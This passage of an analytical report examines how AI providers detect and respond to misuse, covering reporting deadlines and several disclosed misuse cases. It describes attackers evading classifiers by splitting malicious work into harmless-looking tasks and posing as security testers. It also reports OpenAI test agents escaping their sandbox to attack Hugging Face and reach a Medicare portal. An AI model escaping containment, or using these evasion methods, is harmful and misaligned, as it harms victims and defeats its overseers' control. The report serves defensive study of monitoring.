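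The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, or when. A well-publicised jailbreak might attract more attackers. Because the published run doesn't include a repair of the safeguards, it can't show how quickly risk would fall after one. Attackers could save the answers they got during the month, so the risk would probably stay above its earlier level for some time.

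A developer has little reason to trust its own one-month deadline if it has never tried to meet it. Clymer and colleagues recommend running drills before release.

### The same argument applied to fast harms

A month is too long if a jailbreak lets people cause large-scale harm within days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such cases to future work.

The 11-day ARTEX campaign would have ended long before a one-month response was complete. If the targets were spread evenly over the 11 days and only one provider was involved, as assumed earlier, a fix after 24 hours would have spared about 91 per cent of the targets. That would require the provider to identify the jailbreak on the first day and the retrained classifier to work immediately.

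The uplift model also fits such attacks badly. It assigns no chance of success to attempts that last less than two weeks, and it sets a fixed limit on how many requests a day can help an attacker, whereas an agent can use thousands.

For fast harms, a provider could restrict access before it investigates, instead of after. Suppose it receives one credible report of a serious jailbreak each week and needs eight hours to check it. If it switches off the affected feature during every check, honest users lose that feature for about 5 per cent of the time. That may be acceptable for a specialised hacking tool, but it would be very disruptive for a model that businesses use all day.

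The provider could instead base its safety case on prevention, by checking answers before the user receives them and giving the riskiest capabilities only to vetted users. Defences outside the model also help. Clymer and colleagues give the example of using AI to find and fix software flaws, which they model as lowering either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage it does.

### Detection targets, recalibration and escalation

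Sidhu and colleagues recommend that each organisation set a target for mean time to detection that is proportionate to the system's risk, and review it periodically. Exceeding the target should trigger escalation, for instance an external audit. They accept that harms without a clear beginning will take longer to detect.

Their guidelines set no figures and include no matching target for the time between an alarm and a countermeasure. A provider could therefore meet its detection target while alarms go unreviewed for three weeks. A single target for the whole period from the first visible sign to the countermeasure would avoid this.

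Sidhu and colleagues also recommend recalibrating alarm thresholds on a regular schedule, such as monthly or quarterly, and after any model update, change to the safety filters or marked shift in use. Monitors can drift over time, missing more attacks or raising more false alarms. If recalibration happened only quarterly, attackers who found wording that the monitor missed could use it for an average of about six weeks before the next recalibration.

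Daily retraining, as in the safety case, would shorten that period, but the provider would have to test every new version on harmless traffic. An untested update could cause enough false alarms to overwhelm the review team overnight.

Reviewers who see too many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Sidhu and colleagues suggest ranking alarms, merging duplicates and sending each to the right team. Software may suppress some alarms under rules that auditors can inspect, but it must not hide severe ones or those of a new type.

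They also want organisations to set limits for false alarms and missed incidents and to count both. A provider can count a missed incident only if it learns of it another way, such as from a victim or a journalist. In one study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in generative AI cloud services. The study covered production incidents in general, so the share for misuse may be quite different.

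Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published policies of 11 developers. About half of the developers described a dedicated framework for responding to incidents, and others may have one that they don't publish.

### Legal deadlines for reporting

Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management for advanced AI is still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions are starting to require some practices by law. The table compares three sets of reporting rules for developers of the most capable models.

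| Rules | When the clock starts | General deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The provider becomes aware of the incident | Up to 15 days, depending on severity | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
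| New York, from 1 January 2027 | The developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident occurred | 72 hours | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The EU deadlines come from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Providers may show compliance in other ways, and the European Commission could begin enforcement in August 2026 (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The two-day deadline also applies if the provider reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the five-day deadline. After the first report, signatories must send updates every four weeks and a final report within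 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025).

Counsel Stack reproduces the California statute, which contains that state's deadlines. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* summarizes the amended New York law, including its deadlines, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the law's starting date.

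New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, and the difference in when the deadlines start running could matter even more. California requires a report only once an incident has definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). If a developer suspects on day 2 that its model contributed to an attack and confirms it on day 21, New York would require a report by day 5 and California by day 36.

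Both states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, and it excludes most misuse. Of the four categories Sidhu and colleagues list, three cover theft of or tampering with a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model that deceives its developer. The fourth, and the most relevant to misuse, is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which a California State Assembly analysis describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A fraud or a data theft would rarely do that much harm.

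The definition also seems to exclude a planned attack that a provider discovers before it happens. If a monitor detects preparations for a biological attack in week 3, no harm has occurred yet. The 24-hour rule doesn't appear to apply either, because it covers incidents that already meet the definition and still pose an imminent risk. The provider can still call the police, but these rules don't seem to require it.

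For misuse, then, the legal clock usually starts after the harm has begun, so a report can protect only later victims. The ARTEX campaign shows how much the deadlines could matter, although it probably wouldn't have met either state's definition. A report after 24 hours would have spared 91 per cent of the targets, compared with 82 per cent after two days, 73 per cent after 72 hours and 55 per cent after five days. After 15 days the campaign would already have been over. These figures again assume that the targets were spread evenly over time. They also assume that the clock started with the first attack and that the authorities could stop the campaign as soon as a report arrived, though real authorities would need time to act.

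These reports may do more to help governments learn from incidents than to stop attacks in progress. California's reporting portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, accepts confidential reports from the public as well as from developers. By 1 January 2027, the state's emergency office must send the legislature its first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

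### Warnings between providers

These deadlines concern reports to public authorities, but another provider may be better placed to stop the attacker's next step. The espionage group that switched between Claude, Gemini and Codex could have kept using two of them after the third banned it. Suppose a banned attacker moves to a second provider the next day, and that provider would need ten days to detect the misuse on its own. A warning from the first provider that same day could save most of those ten days.

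Providers can share technical evidence more freely than names. A jailbreak prompt or a piece of malicious code needn't identify anyone, and another provider can add it to its classifiers' training data. Sharing names, payment details or network addresses makes it easier to find the attacker, but it also spreads mistakes. If three providers close a person's accounts because one of them raised a false alarm, that person may lose access to most of the leading models.

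A shared warning is therefore a good reason for the second provider to watch an account more closely, but a weak reason to ban it without further evidence. The recipient also needs to know how many providers investigated independently, because three warnings based on the same alarm are no stronger than one.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of an incident may be scattered among cloud companies, app developers and other partners. They list as an open problem how these organisations should divide responsibility for monitoring.

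### Automatic action or human review

In the earlier example, two automatic checks produced 108 alarms a day, about 100 of them false, and each case waited a little under two hours for review. If the provider suspends all 108 accounts until they are reviewed, it stops the eight attackers almost two hours sooner, but about 100 innocent people lose access for that time.

With about 12 false alarms for every real one, suspending an account after an alarm is worthwhile if an hour of an attacker's access does at least 12 times as much harm as an hour's suspension does to a harmless user. Help with a biological weapon easily meets that condition, but a fake product review may not. If the provider acted on the first monitor's alarms alone, of which one in 1,100 was real, the ratio would have to be about 1,100 to 1.

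Temporary suspension also stops being mild if the queue grows. In the overloaded version of the example, suspending every flagged account would have locked out more than 2,500 innocent people at once, some for about three weeks. A provider can limit this by ending a suspension automatically if nobody reviews the case within, say, a day. That would also let some attackers back in, so it suits less serious suspicions.

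The harm from a false alarm varies widely between users. Someone who loses access to a chatbot for two hours may only be annoyed, but suspending a business account can shut down an app with thousands of customers. False alarms also repeatedly affect the same people, such as security testers and virologists, because their ordinary work resembles misuse. The verification programmes described earlier can spare them repeated suspensions.

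Clymer and colleagues include a warning before a ban, but no appeal. Sidhu and colleagues' survey doesn't cover appeals either. An appeal can correct mistakes only if users know about it and someone examines the case from scratch.

A provider can save work by banning every flagged account and reviewing only appeals. Suppose it bans 108 accounts each day, and 60 of the 100 innocent users appeal. Even if all eight attackers appeal too, reviewers have 68 cases instead of 108. But the other 40 innocent users lose their accounts without anyone checking the alarm, and over a year that adds up to 14,600 people. If reviewers instead examined every case before a ban and wrongly confirmed 5 per cent of the false alarms, about 1,800 innocent people a year would need to appeal.

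To contest a decision, a user has to know what it was based on. A security tester who learns that the provider suspects an unauthorised break-in can send the contract that permits the work. But if the provider also reveals which command set off the alarm, an attacker can learn how to avoid triggering it next time. If the provider names the suspected offence but not the exact signal, honest users can respond with evidence, and a reviewer who didn't make the original decision can examine it.

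Appeals matter more when identity checks are strict. If checks are weak, a wrongly banned person can open another account, but so can an attacker. Checks strict enough to keep an attacker out also keep out a wrongly banned person until someone corrects the mistake.

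## What disclosed cases show about detection delay

A provider can plan its response time, but only real attacks show how early its monitoring detects misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI publish accounts of misuse they have stopped, and the table gives reconstructed timelines for six of these cases.

The espionage case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The next four come from Anthropic's September 2026 report, which also covers the distillation campaigns. The last comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), as described in Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*.

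| Case | First activity | First alarm | What raised it | Known harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage (GTG-1002) | Not disclosed | Mid-September 2025 | Sustained activity | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets | Anthropic banned accounts and warned victims over ten days |
| Virus research, request blocked | Not disclosed | May 2026 | A classifier | None known | Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 |
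| Virus research, request answered | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None known, but the user got the help | Anthropic banned the account, date not disclosed |
| Fake dating apps | By April 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | AI personas posing as people talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks | Anthropic banned the accounts, date not disclosed |
| Fabricated news sites | Mid-2025 | 11 September 2025 | Near-identical articles on several sites | At least 8,913 articles, few readers | Anthropic banned the account between December 2025 and August 2026 |
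| Comments on X written with ChatGPT | By February 2026 | By February 2026 | Unclear | Six X accounts posted the comments | OpenAI banned accounts by 25 February 2026 |

None of these rows has enough dates to calculate a lead time. Only the news sites have a rough starting date, which is when the operators registered their web addresses. They may have begun using Claude at a different time.

### A campaign that looked harmless task by task

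Anthropic attributes the espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The attackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks for Claude, which did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and their software kept track of the attack across sessions over several days.

Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, but doesn't say whether the monitor reacted to the speed of the requests, their number or their combined content. At its peak the software carried out several operations a second, faster than any person could, and a monitor of access patterns might have flagged that within minutes. Detecting a break-in from the content would probably have taken longer, because the monitor would first have had to link enough of the tasks. The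 case therefore supports combining evidence over time, but it can't show which way of combining it works best.

In its announcement of the case, Anthropic says it detected "suspicious activity" in mid-September 2025 and understood what it was only after investigating. The company took ten days to map the whole operation and banned accounts as it found them, so its response time may have been short for the first account and as long as ten days for the last.

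Individual intrusions moved much faster than that. In Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, breaking in and exploring the system, and two to six hours copying and sorting a database. The human operators needed at most half an hour to approve those steps. These figures leave out some of the work in between, but an attacker could probably get from the first scan to stolen data within about a day, in which case an alarm on the second day would come too late to prevent the theft.

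The share of harm avoided is unknown, because Anthropic doesn't say when the successful break-ins happened or how many more the group would have managed. A provider that relied on Claude's own reports would also have counted too many victims, because Claude often exaggerated its findings to the attackers and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work.

Anthropic also found signs that the group had given other teams access to some of the systems it broke into. Those teams could continue without Claude, so a ban would not have stopped them. Warning the victims could stop them if the victims then found the intruders and shut them out.

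### One request blocked, others answered

The clearest early alarm in the table came from a classifier that screens biology requests. In May 2026, it blocked a request for help with a grant application for virus research. The applicants were still seeking funding, so any harm was probably far off.

A block of this kind is weak evidence of misuse, since research on dangerous viruses also leads to vaccines and treatments. Anthropic's staff investigated further because the application described the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform used a service with zero data retention, which keeps no record of request contents, so a later search of the logs might have found nothing.

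Anthropic disclosed four other biological cases, and in three of them its classifiers let most or all of the work through. In one, the answered request in the table, a reseller's customer used Claude to draft a whole grant application in about an hour. Anthropic doesn't explain how it noticed this. The clues it lists concern the account, which had a randomly generated email address and shared network addresses with a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned.

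In the other two cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from a region it doesn't serve, so it didn't have to prove what the research was for. It couldn't use this rule against someone doing the same work in a country where Claude is available.

Anthropic designed these classifiers to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons, so they worked as designed when they let this research through. The company concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in advanced research, and that providers also need information about the account and the institution behind it. That information is also ambiguous. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

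The remaining researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all on Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic believes that stronger classifiers on its other models forced the researcher to use the weakest ones. If so, the safeguards limited how much Claude helped but did not stop the researcher from using it, and a monitor that covered only the most capable models would have missed this activity.

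### Alarms that came during the harm

A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, while Claude wrote the messages of about 4,700 invented people. Users paid to keep talking to them. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, so each day of delay in detection allowed roughly 170,000 more.

A monitor reading one conversation would have had trouble recognising this, because the instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play app and neither the deception nor the payments were visible within a conversation. However, in a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude's written reasoning identified the harm, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress, even though its replies stayed in character. A monitor of the model's reasoning might have flagged those conversations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether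 one was running.

The dates for the fabricated news sites are hard to interpret. Anthropic says it detected signs of coordination on 11 September 2025, when several of the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes. But the report covers only operations that the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards. If both dates are right, at least 81 days passed between the first sign and the ban. Investigators may instead have found the September articles later and given their publication date as the detection date.

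Anthropic describes this case as an early disruption because the sites had hardly any real readers, but by then the operators had published nearly 9,000 articles in about 20 languages. Whether detection came before the harm depends on whether the harm is publishing false news or people reading it.

The same question applies to all nine influence operations in the report. Anthropic said it may notice such an operation "while the operation is still being built", according to an Associated Press article carried by WHDH. That is an advantage over social networks, which usually notice an operation only once its posts are circulating. Even so, some material from each of the nine reached an outside platform or a broadcaster. Anthropic rated eight on a six-step scale of how far content spreads, placing one in the lowest category, three in the second, three in the third and one in the fourth.

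Alarms seem to have come later in the cyber cases. One attacker used a stolen API key, the credential that gives software access to a model, for about three weeks to attack further organisations. A politically motivated hacker used only stolen keys for a month and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Some break-ins by other attackers in the report took only two or three hours, so an alarm after three weeks could have helped only later victims.

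### Where the first sign came from

Only one of the six cases in the table, the blocked grant application, clearly triggered an alarm before the model helped and before any harm occurred. A content check raised that alarm, in a field where Anthropic blocks a wide range of requests. The espionage campaign became visible through its sustained activity, and the news sites through what they published. The first sign of misuse in the other three cases is unclear.

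The nine influence operations give a slightly better idea of who notices misuse. Anthropic credits its own detection systems in two and its own investigations in five, but it doesn't say what prompted most of those investigations.

Outsiders provided the first sign in the other two cases. An investigative project called All Eyes on Wagner reported an operator who was producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to its platform after earlier misuse led Anthropic to a network in Kenya. One provider's warning thus helped another, although neither company has disclosed how many days it saved.

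Attackers can also reveal themselves through routine office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write social media posts under invented identities, including Chinese immigrants to the United States. The same accounts asked it to polish internal work reports that showed how the operation protected itself from discovery. Such a report is much stronger evidence of misuse than a political post, which an honest user might also want help with.

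Refusals could have served as early warnings in several cases. One Iranian actor used free accounts across 16 organisations registered with Anthropic to build malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of the actor's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent once the actor split the work into small pieces and spread it over later sessions. Anthropic doesn't disclose whether it linked the accounts and used the earlier refusals to judge the later requests.

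Internal investigations into suspected weapons development uncovered four of the report's six weapons cases. In one of these, classifiers had blocked many but not all of a group's requests, and the group had divided its work so that no single session revealed its purpose. Another weapons case has an unusually clear starting date of mid-May 2026. Since the report covers disruptions up to August, Anthropic must have stopped that operation within about three and a half months.

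### What the bans stopped

Even an early alarm may have little effect if the user can regain access. After the blocked grant application, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relays that hid its users' locations. The operator had access again within days. The platform's developer then set it up to send other companies' more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the results.

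Classifiers blocked the original requests, but neither they nor the bans stopped the project. The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* is therefore accurate about the requests but could give the wrong impression that the research stopped.

Other users were detected only after they had built tools that worked without the model, so closing their accounts could not undo what they had gained. A consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban interrupted further development but left the system working. The weapons group that had split up its requests also had tools that worked without Claude.

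A ban worked better against a company that was building software to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic banned the company's account in June 2026, while the project was still a pilot, and found no evidence that anyone had yet used the software's later stages against real people. This is probably the report's best example of an alarm with a positive time margin, but the size of the margin is unknown without a date for the first alarm.

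### Delays involving OpenAI's own agents

Two incidents from 2026 have more precise dates, but neither is customer misuse. In both, the developer's own agents did something it hadn't authorised.

The better documented case began during tests of OpenAI models' hacking skills. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they escaped through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

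| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and getting unauthorised internet access | −46 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning the internal network | −14 |
| 5 July | An alert leads responders to a compromised Artifactory server | −6 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 to 2 |
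| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it to the attack | 9 |

The lead time was minus eight days measured from OpenAI's detection on 19 July, but plus 14 days measured from the alarm on 27 June. The monitor had worked, and responders traced its alarm to the test, but they didn't use the lead time because the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the test.

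OpenAI responded quickly on 5 July, taking the server offline that day and adding restrictions over two days. But the tests resumed on 7 July, and within two days an agent had used a different, unknown flaw to get out again. A time margin calculated from the first countermeasure would be comfortably positive, even though the attack succeeded.

OpenAI was also slow to realise that the attack on Hugging Face and its own incident were the same event. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. It made the connection four days later, when it asked for help cancelling some exposed Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day.

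By that time the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and copied four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the tests, according to *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

Outsiders have examined the attack more closely than the delay. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins after the alarms of 27 June and 5 July and ends before OpenAI's detection on 19 July. The explanation of why the company missed its earlier chances therefore comes largely from its own investigation, although the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings.

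The second incident reportedly took much longer to come to light. OpenAI's agents accessed an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and it told the Australian government on 10 September. That is 84 days from access to notification, including at least ten after OpenAI knew.

These delays don't carry over directly to misuse by customers. The models in the Hugging Face incident ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and the company says those safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe. But OpenAI also controlled the agents and the machines they started from, and a provider has less control when an attacker runs the tools. The incident at least shows that a provider can have an alarm two weeks early and still respond too late.

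### Why the cases give no detection rate

Calculating a monitor's recall requires a count of the misuse it missed. The published cases, like the study of 832 banned accounts, include only misuse that was caught, so adding more of them wouldn't provide that count.

The cases aren't a fair sample of what providers catch either. Anthropic says that they "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel. A crude fraud that a filter stopped at the first message is unlikely to be chosen, and leaving out such early successes makes detection look slower than it is. Providers also have an interest in leaving out embarrassing failures, which would make detection look better. Anthropic publishes some failures, including a surveillance case in which Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention, but readers can't tell how many it left out.

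Long campaigns are also overrepresented, because a provider has more chances to notice them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 campaigns last five days and 50 last 100 days, and that a provider has a 2 per cent chance of noticing each campaign on any day it runs. It catches 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent, of the short campaigns and 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, of the long ones. Short campaigns, which leave the least time to respond, would then make up only about one in ten of the campaigns it reports, although they were half of all campaigns.

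A cut-off date has the opposite effect, making delays look shorter than they are. A report published in September can't include a campaign that began in March if the provider doesn't notice it until December, so any recent set of cases is missing the longest delays.

Providers withhold some dates and names for good reasons. The New York Times reports that Anthropic left out the researchers, institutions and countries in its biological cases, partly because it was unsure of the researchers' aims. Exact dates could also help attackers work out which action set off an alarm. But these omissions prevent outsiders from checking how long detection took, and for most of these cases they don't even know when the activity began.

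Sometimes the provider doesn't know the dates itself. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI notes that attackers rarely use only one platform and may use different AI models for different steps. A provider may therefore receive its first request months after an operation began elsewhere. Anthropic says that it can't see what happens in an influence operation once the content leaves Claude, and relies on public sources and other companies to find out.

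Tips from outsiders could give a partial estimate of recall. If outsiders reported 40 operations to a provider in a year, and it had already flagged 30 of them, its recall for operations of that kind would be about 75 per cent. Its recall across all operations might be lower, since those that outsiders notice are probably easier to detect. Anthropic mentions two such tips among its nine influence cases, but does not say how many others it received or how many tips concerned accounts it was already investigating.
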